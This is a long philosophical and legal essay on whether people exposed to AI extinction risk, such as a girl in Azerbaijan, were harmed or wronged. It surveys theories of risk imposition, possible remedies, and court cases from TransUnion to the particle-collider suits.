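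Writers on harm also disagree about what to compare a victim's situation with. Perry holds that a harm must leave someone worse off than she was *before*, while Feinberg and Bowen ask whether she is worse off than she *would have been*. If exposure does set back an interest, a woman who was forty when the danger began has been harmed on either test, because she was safer at thirty-nine. A baby born during the danger period has been harmed on Perry's test only if the danger grew after her birth. On the other test she has been harmed, provided that she would also have been born in a world where nobody built dangerous AI.

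Some writers on liability take a position like Perry's. *Unrealized Torts* (2002) argues that negligence law gives people a duty to take care not to cause actual injuries, but no separate duty to avoid creating risks of them. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that if liability requires harm, nobody should be liable for risk in the frequency sense.

Rowe asks how a risk could set back someone's interests. If risk is a matter of evidence, it doesn't affect the victim, as his reply to Oberdiek shows. If it is an objective chance, he asks when the harm occurs. In his version of the lottery machine, the gun fires at Adam if ball 13 comes out. There is no risk before Beth switches the machine on, and the outcome is settled once a ball comes out, so the harm would have to occur while the balls are tumbling. But if a perfect predictor foresaw that ball 13 would stay in, a guardian of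 Adam's interests who heard the prediction wouldn't pay anything to stop the machine. If the risk were itself a harm, she should be willing to pay something.

The guardian test works well for AI. If a model's weights settled from the start that it would never turn on people, a guardian of the girl who knew this would pay nothing to have the company delete it. A guardian who didn't know might pay a great deal, but only out of ignorance. Rowe's argument is less convincing if the system's behaviour depended on some physical event that nobody could predict even in principle, because then even the best-informed guardian would have paid to remove the danger. So a claimant who relies on objective risk would need to show that her survival depended on such an event, and it is hard to see how she could.

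To show that the developer did wrong, the survivors need only the evidence it had at the time, but a risk defined by that evidence seems unable to harm anyone. An objective risk is more plausibly a harm, but they probably can't prove there was one.

### Counting one injury twice

Anyone who calls risk a harm also has to explain how to count it when the risk comes true. In an example adapted from Bowen, someone exposes Mia to a 50% chance of a severe electric shock and Tom to a 25% chance of the same shock, and both of them get it. If the shock counts as a harm of 100, and the risks count in proportion as 50 for Mia and 25 for Tom, then Mia's total is 150 and Tom's is 125. But their injuries are the same, and it would be absurd to compensate Mia more because hers was more likely.

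Finkelstein and Placani reply that the injury absorbs the risk. Placani compares the exposure to a seed, which nobody counts in addition to the plant once it has grown. On this view, Mia and Tom would both end up with 100, and the risk would count separately only when no injury followed.

Bowen doubts that this works. If exposure is a harm in its own right, it is hard to say why that harm should disappear as soon as something worse happens. The numbers also seem wrong. Without the shock, Mia would have suffered a harm of 50 and Tom one of 25, so the same shock made Mia worse off by 50 and Tom by 75. Placani might say that exposure and injury inflict a single insult, so there is nothing to add up. But a greater risk is presumably a greater insult, in which case Mia still suffers the greater one.

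Survivors of the danger period would not be compensated for both exposure and injury, because their exposure never led to an injury. But it is unclear whether their exposure counts as a harm at all. If the harm is proportional to the risk, a one-in-ten chance of death for eight billion people is as much harm as 800 million deaths, even if AI kills nobody. Someone who believes exposure is a harm could reject this proportional measure, but would then have to offer another.

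Fear does not raise this puzzle. Someone who dreads an electric shock for a week before getting it suffers more than someone who gets the same shock without warning, and few people would object to counting the dread as well as the burns. This is a good reason to think that fear is a separate harm and that mere exposure is not.

### Fear and changed plans

Suppose the housemate confesses in the morning. The woman may be terrified, buy a lock or move out. Bowen calls these harms, as would everyone else in the debate, but she suffers them only because she learned of the risk. Likewise, a rancher asleep near the Trinity test ran the same risk as Segrè but did not suffer his terror beforehand.

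Fear can also last for years. The sociologist Kai Erikson uses the term "chronic disaster" for the slow, cumulative harm of living with toxic substances. People who spent a decade expecting AI to kill their children might describe their lives similarly.

Changing one's plans because of a risk can do more harm than fearing it. A couple who decided against having children because they expected the world to end have lost something that money can hardly replace. A man who spent his pension at fifty because he did not expect to reach seventy is worse off only because humanity survived and he has nothing left to live on. His loss is unusual among those that extinction risk causes, because he is alive to sue for it. A lawyer who gave up her practice to work on AI safety may be poorer but prefer her new work, so it is harder to judge whether she was harmed.

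The developer would question whether it caused these losses, since fear depends on what people believe about a system, and those beliefs may come from a bad newspaper article. Someone frightened of a harmless system loses as much sleep as someone frightened of a deadly one. This defence is weak if the company's own leaders said the danger was serious, since they should have expected people to believe them. It is stronger if the company said little and the warnings came from its critics. Courts also have their own rules about when fear alone entitles someone to damages.

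This ground covers far fewer people than exposure does. To count them, researchers would have to ask people in a survey what they gave up or suffered, and whether the risk of extinction was the reason, because people also worry about AI taking their jobs. If one in twenty of the eight billion people exposed had a real loss of this kind, that would be 400 million people. The other 7.6 billion would include the girl, every baby, and anyone who heard the warnings but didn't worry.

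### Which exposed people have suffered a harm

The table shows who has been harmed by exposure alone. It leaves out fear and changed plans, which are harms on every view in it.

| View | Who has suffered a harm | The girl in Azerbaijan |
|---|---|---|
| Finkelstein | Everyone who wanted not to be in danger | Yes |
| Finkelstein, with Bowen's point about Dan | At most, people who want safety for its own sake | Probably not |
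| Oberdiek | People able to plan their own lives, which excludes newborns | Yes, if the risk took away any safe option |
| Placani, as she argues it | Nobody, unless the developer meant to kill | No |
| Placani, extended to reckless developers | Everyone, if the developer had no justification | Yes |
| Perry | Nobody through the risk as such, though an insult might count | Only if she suffered an indignity |
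| Rowe | Nobody through the risk itself | No |

Perry and Rowe have the stronger argument that risk is not in itself a harm. Finkelstein's view would give the girl the simplest claim, but it fails if she wanted to be safe only in order to live. The extended version of Placani's view is more promising, but it makes the harm depend on whether the developer was entitled to take the risk. If a claimant could prove that the developer was not entitled to take it, she would already have shown that the developer wronged her. She would need to show that the wrong was also a harm only if developers owe nothing for wrongs that do no harm.

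## Whether exposure can wrong someone it does not harm, and what is then owed

The girl in Azerbaijan may have been wronged without being harmed, like the landlady whose lodger read her diary. The philosopher Corey Katz says that a person who shows that someone wronged her may resent the wrongdoer, demand an apology and sue for compensation. But in his example a car hits and injures her. If nobody were hurt, she could understandably still resent the driver, but it is less clear what she would sue for.

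### A right not to be put at risk

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on his sleeping housemate and she is unharmed. He has imposed what Thomson called a pure risk. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, finds several signs that he infringes her rights. No amount of amusement, his own or an audience's, could justify pulling the trigger. Anyone who saw him raise the gun may use force to stop him, and the state may punish him afterwards. Since he did not injure her, the natural explanation is that people have a right not to have others impose risks on them.

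Almost everything people do imposes some risk on others. Making toast has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and driving to work is much more dangerous. If every risk infringes a right, and nobody may infringe rights, then nobody may drive. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, thinks this problem seems to defeat a right against risk imposition unless someone can say how large a risk must be before the right applies.

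A threshold would help the girl's claim. The head of Anthropic estimates the risk at 10–25%, a range that includes the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette, and even the forecasters' 3% is about the risk from a revolver with 33 chambers and one bullet. Any threshold that forbids Russian roulette and permits driving would probably forbid these risks too.

But thresholds give strange results for small risks. Suppose a risk must be at least one in 500,000 to infringe someone's right. A man picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at a woman's head. Her chance of being killed is one in 600,000, so he infringes no right, yet Smith thinks a bystander could still use force to stop him. In McCarthy's example, a man can tip a toxic chemical into a pond, giving the one neighbour who shares it a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or into a river, giving each of a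 million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. With a threshold between those figures, he infringes nobody's right by choosing the river, although the chance that somebody gets hurt is then nearly two in three. Under the same threshold, a developer whose own model added a one-in-a-million risk of extinction could also infringe nobody's right.

McCarthy therefore drops the threshold. He holds that every risk infringes a right, but people may infringe rights when they have good enough reasons. A man who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving drug from someone else's stock if there is no time to ask. In the same way, the toast-maker permissibly infringes his neighbours' rights. Smith objects that rights count for very little if a wish for toast can outweigh one.

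McCarthy also has to explain why nobody may fire one of the 100,000 revolvers, since the risk is about as small as many that people accept. His answer is that the gunman intends to impose a risk and the toast-maker doesn't. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who is offered a slice of toast by a stranger if he fires one of the revolvers at someone. This man wants only the toast, but his act is hardly better than the gunman's. Smith's own solution is a second conception of risk, based on what is normal rather than what is probable.

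Like the man with the broken toaster, AI developers want the product and not the risk that comes with it. The example suggests that not wanting the risk is not much of an excuse. A developer has to rely instead on the value of the product, which is usually greater than the value of the man's toast.

### What the developer could justify to her

Rahul Kumar's "Risking and Wronging" (2015) starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this moral theory, an act is wrong if every set of principles that allows it could reasonably be rejected by someone. As Rowe summarizes Kumar's view, one person wrongs another by failing to treat her as someone he owes a justification.

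Kumar's example is a drunk driver who speeds past without hitting anyone. In Kumar's words, the driver has "taken your life in his hands" without justification. People who use the roads are entitled to expect drivers to keep the danger within limits they could reasonably accept, and the drunk driver violates that expectation even if he hits no one. Kumar can therefore condemn him without condemning a sober and careful driver, who meets it. This doesn't require an exact threshold, but it does require some account of which limits are acceptable.

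Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that Kumar allows people to object to a principle because of what they stand to gain or lose if it is adopted, or because of what it means to permit that kind of conduct at all, whatever its consequences. The girl could make both objections to a principle that lets a company take a one-in-ten risk with everyone's life on its own judgement. She could do so even though she has never heard of AI, because contractualists consider the reasons that anyone in her position would have.

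A man with a disease that only advanced AI could cure in time has a strong reason to reject a ban on developing it. Contractualists compare such complaints person by person and don't add them up, so the developer can't justify the risk just by counting patients. But this man's complaint may be as strong as the complaint of someone exposed to the risk, since he is almost certain to die without the cure.

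She can reply with a principle that neither bans the risky practice nor permits it without limits. Yunmeng Cai, another contractualist whom Endörfer discusses, argues that people can reasonably reject a risky practice if a less risky one would achieve a similar benefit. If six more months of testing would have halved the danger and still left most patients in time for a cure, the company could not justify to the girl its decision to skip that testing. If it had already taken every useful precaution, her complaint would be much weaker. This seems to be the most practical account for a judge, who would consider what the developer could have done differently.

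### Living at someone else's discretion

In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, and some threw rocks or waved guns at them. One of the cars had nearly hit one man's ten-year-old son. The man's wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the test. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) argues that existing accounts of risk imposition miss the point of this complaint, which is about who gets to decide whether people are exposed to a risk.

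Maheshwari and Nyholm draw on republican political theory (unrelated to the American party), which holds that a person is unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in her life, even if he never uses it. The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets her do whatever she likes, but only for as long as he chooses. Maheshwari and Nyholm call this condition domination and find it in risk impositions that combine a difference in power, a dependence that the weaker party can't easily leave, and arbitrary power, meaning power that the people subject to it don't control. They describe domination as a relational harm, but it concerns a person's standing among others, so it doesn't depend on her life going any worse.

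Ordinary driving mostly isn't domination, because drivers and pedestrians depend on one another and everyone has to take precautions. A drunk driver does dominate the people he passes, even if they are his equals in every other way, because their lives briefly depend on what he chooses to do.

The girl fits the description closely because she can't threaten the developer in return, she can't move anywhere safe from extinction, and no institution that answers to her controls what the developer does. Strict regulation in the United States would reduce the domination of Americans but hardly of her, since she can't vote there.

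Domination gives her a complaint even if the AI was harmless, but it is an awkward basis for a claim about past exposure. If what matters is the company's capacity to endanger her, the company dominated her before it trained anything dangerous and still does after the danger has passed. On that view, every state with nuclear weapons dominates her too. Maheshwari and Nyholm can answer that domination comes in degrees. They also hold that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits, which seems too strong. Few people would condemn a country that had no time to consult anyone and launched a rocket to deflect an asteroid, even if the rocket might fall on its neighbours.

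### The wrong of killing and the wrong of risking it

Most people would say that playing Russian roulette on a sleeping man is wrong because he could have been killed. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, takes this answer seriously. She observes that most accounts explain the wrong by something other than the death the risk might have caused, such as a loss of freedom or a disappointed expectation. She thinks that, other things being equal, risking an act is wrong because the act itself is wrong, even if the act never happens.

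Tom Parr and Adam Slavny defended a similar view in 2019. They hold that risking a killing is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that make killing wrong. Maheshwari objects that this view does not cover cases in which the killer's intention is what makes the killing wrong. A man who fires a partly loaded gun intending to kill acts wrongly because he has that intention, not because he has made himself more likely to form it. She avoids the problem by relying on the general fact that killing is wrong.

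Her account explains why a risk of death is worse than an equal risk of a broken arm. It also works when the risk exists only relative to the evidence, as it may for an AI that turns out to have been harmless. On her view, driving is permissible because its benefits outweigh the reason against taking the risk, although killing a pedestrian is not permissible. She doesn't need to hold that the driver has infringed anybody's rights.

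Maheshwari asks why the act is wrong, but a claim also requires that the act wronged the claimant. If the developer had killed the girl, it would have wronged her, so if risking her death is wrong for the same reason, it seems natural to think that the risk wronged her too. Maheshwari allows that her explanation and the others can all be true, and a claimant could use several at once.

### Liability for the risk itself

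The developer may owe the girl no money even if it wronged her. On a simple picture of tort law, a person who carelessly injures someone must pay for the injury, so a claimant has to prove both carelessness and the loss it caused. McCarthy requires carelessness but not loss. He holds that, roughly and other things being equal, anyone who infringes a right owes compensation for it. Since he thinks imposing a risk infringes a right, the person who imposes it owes compensation even if the harm never occurs.

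Handfield and Pisciotta defend this view in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* They begin with McCarthy's case of Jones, a hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, slightly raising her chance of an incurable cancer. No sum will make up for her death if the court waits until she is dying, but if it orders payment now, it can award an amount for which she might have agreed to run the risk. They also think that liability for actual injury depends too much on luck. If two hunters shoot carelessly towards the same man and one hits him, only that hunter has to pay, though the other was just as careless.

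McCarthy answers the objection that nobody pays for near misses by arguing that people do, in a way. Someone who exposes another person to a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 can give her $10 immediately or guarantee to pay her the $100 if she loses it. Both leave her prospects as good as they were before. On this view, a careful driver who passes a pedestrian has already compensated her, because he would have had to pay if he had hit her. This also makes the objection about ordinary driving easier to answer, because drivers don't have to hand out money at every crossing even if every journey infringes a great many rights.

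An AI developer can't give a guarantee of this kind, since extinction would leave nobody to honour it or collect on it. Of McCarthy's two methods, only immediate payment would compensate the girl.

Handfield and Pisciotta add a method in which everyone who imposes a risk is liable for its expected cost, but only the injured collect. Suppose ten people drive, and each exposes each of the other nine to a 5% risk of a $200 injury. Each driver owes $10 to a pool for each of the other nine, and whoever is hurt receives $200 from it. If an AI developer paid into such a pool, the money would go to people hurt in lesser accidents. The girl would get nothing, although the developer would have paid in full for endangering her.

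The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein objects that liability for risk can't explain why the law requires carelessness or why it measures damages by the claimant's loss. Handfield and Pisciotta answer that one can define imposing a risk as failing to take the care the law requires, and that the loss is the right measure whenever the compensation takes the form of a guarantee. Ripstein also says that courts which seem to pay for risk are really paying for a lost chance. Handfield and Pisciotta reply that these are two descriptions of one event, since burning a man's lottery ticket both takes away his chance of the jackpot and exposes him to a risk of not getting it. They don't answer Ripstein's wider complaint that liability for risk would rest on a different basis from the rest of the law.

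Perry's view that risk is not in itself a harm becomes another objection if one adds that people should pay only for harm. Perry doesn't add this, and Handfield and Pisciotta reject it, because McCarthy's theory requires only that imposing the risk be wrong. They are right that the theory is consistent, but they support it mainly with Jones's case, and her claim is most persuasive while she doesn't know whether she will get cancer. If she had first asked for the money at ninety, in perfect health, fewer people would think that the scientists still owed it. The survivors of the danger period are in the same position as Jones at ninety. McCarthy can say that the debt arose when the scientists exposed Jones and doesn't lapse because she was lucky, just as people think a forgotten insurance premium is still owed.

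The lawyer Glen Robinson reached a similar proposal by thinking about deterrence. He wanted to let people exposed to toxic substances sue for the value of the risk without waiting to fall ill, so that careless companies would pay for all the risk they create, not only for injuries that can be traced to them. Vincent (2004) argues in *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk* that existing tort principles do not support this. Claimants ordinarily have to prove a loss, the defendant's fault and a causal link between the two. Without a loss, the first requirement fails and the evidence for the others is weak. She concludes that Robinson's scheme would need reforms as thorough as replacing fault-based accident law altogether. She also believes that claimants should have suffered a real loss, but she doesn't argue for that in the paper, so her case is about how much of the law would have to change.

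### Why an injured farmer has a better claim

Endörfer's work shows what might be wrong with paying everyone a little. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, is one of ten million people living under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by a piece of falling aircraft. Debris tears off his arm, and full compensation would be $500,000. The airlines could have promised that sum to anyone injured or given everyone under the flight paths 50 cents. Either scheme would cost about $5 million, since ten injuries are expected. But under the second, the airlines would owe Jeb nothing more than his 50 cents, which Endörfer calls callous.

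He directs this objection at *ex ante contractualists*, who judge a principle by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. They can't explain why Jeb should have the larger sum, because 50 cents for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 are equally good to a person who is indifferent to risk. *Ex post contractualists* can insist that Jeb have the larger sum, because they give full weight to the injury that somebody will foreseeably suffer.

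The girl may have kept both her arms, but that doesn't rule out compensation. Endörfer argues that a small payment to everyone is no substitute for a large payment to the victim. This argument has force when a victim will be alive to receive the money, but extinction leaves none. It therefore doesn't give the girl a claim, but it doesn't count against one either.

She also cannot rely on the stricter ex post view to show that the developer should have stopped. Endörfer treats an injury as foreseeable only if it is close to certain that somebody will suffer it. With ten million people under the flight paths, an injury to somebody is nearly certain. Extinction is different because everyone shares the same fate, so a 10% risk leaves a 90% chance that nobody is killed. Endörfer accepts that even ex post contractualists might then discount the burden by its improbability. The girl would then have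 the same complaint on both views, that she faced a one-in-ten chance of losing her life.

### Remedies for a wrong without a loss

In Hayenhjelm's *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, a thief named Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle. A new bicycle makes up for the loss, which Anderson could have suffered without a theft, but it does not address the theft itself. If compensation means leaving someone no worse off, as Robert Nozick defined it, a person who was wronged but lost nothing is owed no compensation. Hayenhjelm also imagines a bully who pays his victim in full after each attack, so that the payments look like a price for doing what he likes. Peter Railton had already made the same objection to using compensation to legitimize risks that people never agreed to.

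Hayenhjelm concludes that a payment can right a wrong if it expresses regret. She calls this apologetic compensation and thinks it can be enough even if it doesn't repair every loss. This helps the girl, who has no loss to repair. But it means that the same sum could count as righting the wrong if one company paid it and as a price if another did. A developer that paid everyone while preparing to do the same thing again would be in the position of the bully.

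An apology without money is the most direct answer to the complaint that the developer treated her life as its own to risk. Since she may never have known about the danger, the developer would also have to tell her what it did. *Moral Vulnerability and the Task of Reparations*, which deals with far graver injustices such as mass violence, argues that reparations are most deeply about whether wronged people have the standing to call wrongdoers to account. To give people that standing, an AI company would have to publish its test results and internal risk estimates, and answer questions about them from people outside its own country. Words alone would probably seem insincere from a company that had become rich by taking the risk.

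A token payment makes the apology cost the company money. Paying a dollar to each of eight billion people would cost $8 billion, a large sum for most companies, though a dollar is almost nothing to most people. The payment would not be a remedy for the girl, who might wonder why the company had not built a hospital in her district instead.

McCarthy's view supports paying money for the loss of security. It is doubtful that this money would compensate the girl for a loss, because she now has the life that her security was meant to protect. It makes better sense as a fee. Someone who takes a neighbour's car for the weekend without asking, and returns it undamaged with a full tank, may still owe what it would have cost to hire it. The neighbour lost nothing, but the car was his to lend and he could have charged for it. The girl's safety was likewise hers to risk. But she might have refused to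 run the risk at any price, and a fee set afterwards treats her as though she had agreed. Hayenhjelm warns against inferring consent from what people would supposedly not mind, and adds that the desperately poor may accept very little for taking a risk.

A *gain-based remedy* takes away what the wrongdoer gained from the wrong. If a man secretly lets his neighbour's cottage to tourists while she is abroad and leaves it spotless, he has cost her nothing, but most people would think he should hand over the rent. This remedy suits the girl's case because it doesn't require a loss. In *Compensation and moral luck*, Heinzelmann (2021) lists ill-gotten gains among five proposed conditions for owing compensation, but she accepts only two as genuine and independent grounds.

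If a company must give up what it gained by wrongly exposing people to risk, it is hard to decide which gains count. If building the system at all was wrong, everything the company earned from it might count. If the company was wrong only to skip precautions, its gain is what it saved by skipping them, and a saving of $2 billion would come to 25 cents for each person alive. A reckless company that went bankrupt without gaining anything would owe nothing. The benefit-sharing that Bostrom and colleagues propose is different, because it would apply even to a developer that had done everything right.

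While the danger lasted, an order to stop would have been worth more to the girl than any of these. It is also the best remedy for domination, because it puts the company under someone else's control, while money leaves the company's power intact. Once the danger has passed, an order can only prevent future dangers.

Only some of these remedies count as compensation. Goodin's *Theories of compensation* describes its function as righting what would otherwise be wrongful injuries to people or their property. Read strictly, that definition seems too narrow. It would exclude all five remedies, because the girl has no injury, yet the neighbour whose car was borrowed can reasonably call his fee compensation. A fee for the risk counts because it is payment for something the developer took from her without asking. A token sum counts if it comes with an admission of wrong. An apology is a form of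 repair but not a payment, and an order to stop is a form of protection. Handing over gains mainly denies the wrongdoer its profit, and would do that equally well if the money went to a public fund.

### If the developer was right to take the risk

Joel Feinberg imagined a backpacker who breaks into a stranger's cabin to save his own life. He does nothing wrong, all things considered, but most people think he should pay for the damage. Chapman, introducing a volume of essays on compensatory justice, reports Loren Lomasky's view that even such a justified invasion of rights upsets a moral balance that only compensation can restore. Gerald Gaus goes further, arguing that compensation can restore the balance only when the invasion was justified.

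McCarthy would agree that a developer would owe the girl something even if it were justified in exposing her to the risk. The contractualists would more often disagree. Kumar thinks that well-run airlines don't wrong the people below, but he also thinks flying is justified partly because anyone hit by debris can claim compensation. If people in the girl's position could likewise accept the building of powerful AI only if everyone were paid, a developer that refused to pay would lose its justification. If they could accept it without payment, she would have no claim.

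The cabin is an imperfect comparison because the backpacker breaks things and eats the owner's food. If he had only slept on the porch and left no trace, he would owe the owner an explanation and some thanks, and perhaps the price of a night's lodging if she asked for it. A developer that was right to take the risk is in much the same position. It has no wrong to apologize for and no wrongful gains to return, so the most the girl could ask for is an explanation and the fee.

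## What courts have done with claims for exposure alone

Courts normally require claimants to show a loss before considering any remedy, and people who came through a danger unharmed have mostly received nothing. The closest cases to a claim over extinction risk concern credit files, asbestos dust, a chemical plant and a particle collider that two men in Hawaii feared would destroy the Earth.

### A woman who gets home safely

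A US federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has *standing*, which means that she has suffered a concrete injury, the defendant caused it, and a ruling in her favour is likely to remedy it. The Supreme Court applied this test to unrealized risk in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly flagged about 8,000 people as possible matches for names on a terrorist watch-list. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* (2021), the company sent reports on only about a quarter of them to third parties. It sent the report on Ramirez to a car dealer. TransUnion's own lawyer told the Court that Ramirez then had trouble getting credit, was humiliated in front of his family and cancelled a holiday. No outsider received a report on the other 6,332 people.

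The Court held, by five votes to four, that those 6,332 people could not sue for damages over the risk that a lender might have seen the alert. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) quotes the central passage, that "the mere risk of future harm, standing alone, cannot qualify as a concrete harm". Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion gives the example of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. The reckless driver exposes her to a risk, but she has no claim for damages because she gets home safely.

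If humanity survives, the girl in Azerbaijan is in this woman's position. Proving that the developer was reckless wouldn't help her, since the Court assumed the driver was reckless. She would do better to sue while the danger lasts, because a risk of future harm can still support a request for an injunction, a court order to prevent the harm, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. A federal court could hear her case then, but would reject her claim once the danger had passed unless the exposure had also caused her a separate injury. Even with standing, she would need to show that the developer was breaking the law.

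Congress could not easily save her claim for damages by passing a law. It had already given consumers a right to sue credit agencies, and Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with three colleagues, complained that the majority had ruled as it did "despite Congress's judgment that such misdeeds deserve redress" (quoted by SCOTUSblog). If Congress entitled everyone exposed to an extinction risk to payment, people who had to sue in federal court to collect would face the same obstacle. State courts, which set their own rules about who may sue, could still hear their claims.

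### Asbestos

English courts have no equivalent of this test, but they reach much the same result because negligence claims require proof of damage. Asbestos cases strain this rule because workers may fall ill many years after breathing the dust.

In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords came close to treating risk itself as damage. Mr Barker had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. He had been exposed while working for two employers, one of them since insolvent, and later as a self-employed plasterer. Nobody could tell which period had caused the disease. The House had decided in 2002 that a worker in this situation could sue any employer who had wrongly increased his risk. In *Barker* it had to decide whether Corus, the successor to one of the employers, should pay for the whole disease or only a share. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if employers are liable for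 creating a risk, then the risk is the damage they caused, and each should pay in proportion to the risk it created. He wrote that chances are "infinitely divisible", as when one person buys a whole book of raffle tickets and another buys a single ticket.

Lord Hoffmann confined this ruling to workers who had fallen ill, so it doesn't help the girl. Lord Scott added that a worker who never contracts the disease can't claim even for the trauma of having been at risk. The House was using risk to divide the damages for a disease that had occurred. Suppose one employer gives a man a 2% chance of a disease and another gives him a 1% chance, and the damages for the disease would be £300,000. If he falls ill, the first pays £200,000 and the second £100,000. If he stays well, neither pays anything, although compensation for the risk alone would come to £6,000 and £3,000.

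*Barker* is more useful for deciding which developer should pay. If several companies had each added to the danger, a judge could divide responsibility between them by probability, as American courts had done for the daughters of women who took the drug DES in pregnancy. About 300 manufacturers had sold the drug over 24 years, and nobody could prove whose pills a particular mother had taken, so courts in California and New York made each company pay according to its share of the market. But the daughters, like Mr Barker, had suffered an injury. As the UK Supreme Court later explained, Parliament reversed the House's rule for mesothelioma cases in the Compensation Act 2006, which made each employer liable for the whole of the damages.

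In *Rothwell* (2007), the House of Lords considered claims from workers who were not ill but had pleural plaques, a benign scarring that shows that asbestos fibres have entered the chest. Law Gazette's *Damages for pleural plaques* reports that the trial judge did not consider the plaques an injury in themselves, but allowed the claims by combining the fibres, the risk of later disease and the workers' anxiety about it. All five Law Lords rejected this approach. Pinsent Masons' *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited* quotes Lord Scott's explanation that "nought plus nought plus nought equals nought", meaning that three things that could not each support a claim could not support one together.

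This arithmetic works only if each item is worth nothing in law, which is easier to accept for the scars than for the anxiety. One of the workers, Mr Grieves, had become clinically depressed, and he lost too. According to Thompsons' *House of Lords rejects pleural plaques claim*, the Lords thought that the risk of disease would not make a person of reasonable fortitude mentally ill, and that the disease his employer should have foreseen had not occurred. An AI developer could make the same arguments against someone who became depressed because she expected AI to kill her family. She could answer that a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying might well make a person of reasonable fortitude mentally ill.

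Some American courts are more willing to compensate fear. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2022) surveys the rules. (This is Ronen Perry, not the Perry who argued that risk is no harm.) Some courts require a physical injury. More allow a claim by anyone the defendant carelessly put in physical danger, and the most liberal ask only whether the distress was foreseeable. Most also require that the distress be serious or produce physical symptoms. An extinction risk puts everyone in physical danger, so a person with severe distress might win under the second rule. The girl felt no distress, so she would lose under all of these rules.

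Michael Buckley's case was harder for the courts because his employer, a railway company, admitted carelessness. The company had exposed Buckley, a pipe fitter, to asbestos for three years. While still healthy, he sued for his fear of cancer and for the cost of medical checks. In 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected the claim for fear because he had suffered no physical impact of the kind the law required, and the claim for medical checks because he had no symptoms.

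### Paying for check-ups

Some American states let healthy people recover the cost of medical tests that a defendant's conduct has made necessary. Lee Ann Sommerville sued under West Virginia's version of this rule on behalf of herself and her neighbours. She alleged that a chemical plant in South Charleston had exposed them to ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, while Union Carbide and then Covestro operated it between 1978 and 2019. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2025) reports that the federal trial court described her injury as an increased risk of "eventually getting cancer". The court relied on *TransUnion* in ruling that she lacked standing.

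The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in August 2025 in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide*. It reasoned that the costs of diagnosis and monitoring are a concrete injury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Union Carbide, Covestro Set to Face Medical Monitoring Suit* (2025). The judges were divided, and Mealey's *Split 4th Circuit Reverses, Says Plaintiff Has Standing In EtO Injury Lawsuit* (2025) notes that the majority based standing on West Virginia law. Business groups asked the full court to reconsider, but it refused in November, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp*. The case then went back to the trial court.

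The appeals court held that needing to pay for tests now is an injury, but not that risk itself is one. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which opposes the ruling, thinks it largely erases this distinction and will encourage frivolous suits by people with no injury.

No medical test could tell the girl whether AI was going to kill her, so the AI system would have to be monitored instead. If a charity spent money testing a company's models because the company would not do it properly, its position would be something like Sommerville's. According to Adar and Perry, the legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky think that someone who creates a danger may have to rescue the people in it or pay for their rescue. That view could support the charity's claim. The claim could outlast the danger, because the charity would still have spent the money, but it would compensate only the testers.

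### The suits against particle colliders

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets near Geneva in which CERN, the European physics laboratory, planned to collide subatomic particles. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) sets out three ways they thought the collider might end the world: a runaway reaction might convert the Earth into a single "strangelet", the Earth might fall into a microscopic black hole, or a particle called a magnetic monopole might start another runaway reaction. The Atlantic Legal Foundation, which opposed the suit, wrote in *But the World Might Explode* that some of the same people had made largely the same claims against an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider.

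The judge, Helen Gillmor, decided the case without ruling on the physics. She thought only one American law might give her jurisdiction, and it required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their "major" actions. The United States had contributed $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion cost, about 9%, and had no vote on how CERN ran it. She held that this involvement was not a major federal action and dismissed the suit. She acknowledged that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in the political process.

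Wagner appealed and lost again in the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), this time because he lacked standing. The judges said he had alleged, at most, that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", but a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. They added that the American government's failure to write an environmental report would not have caused the destruction of the Earth. An order against the government could not have stopped the collider either, because CERN controlled it and Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

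Much of this would not apply to a suit against an AI developer. The claimant could sue the company that built the system, and she would have better evidence. CERN's safety group had concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns", whereas the head of Anthropic has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–25%. The appeals judges asked only for "some credible threat of harm", and a company would find it hard to argue that its own chief executive's estimate was not credible. Their decision is also marked as not precedent, so later courts need not follow it. But Sancho and Wagner wanted an order to stop the experiments, and someone who sued for compensation after the danger had passed would also have to overcome *TransUnion*.

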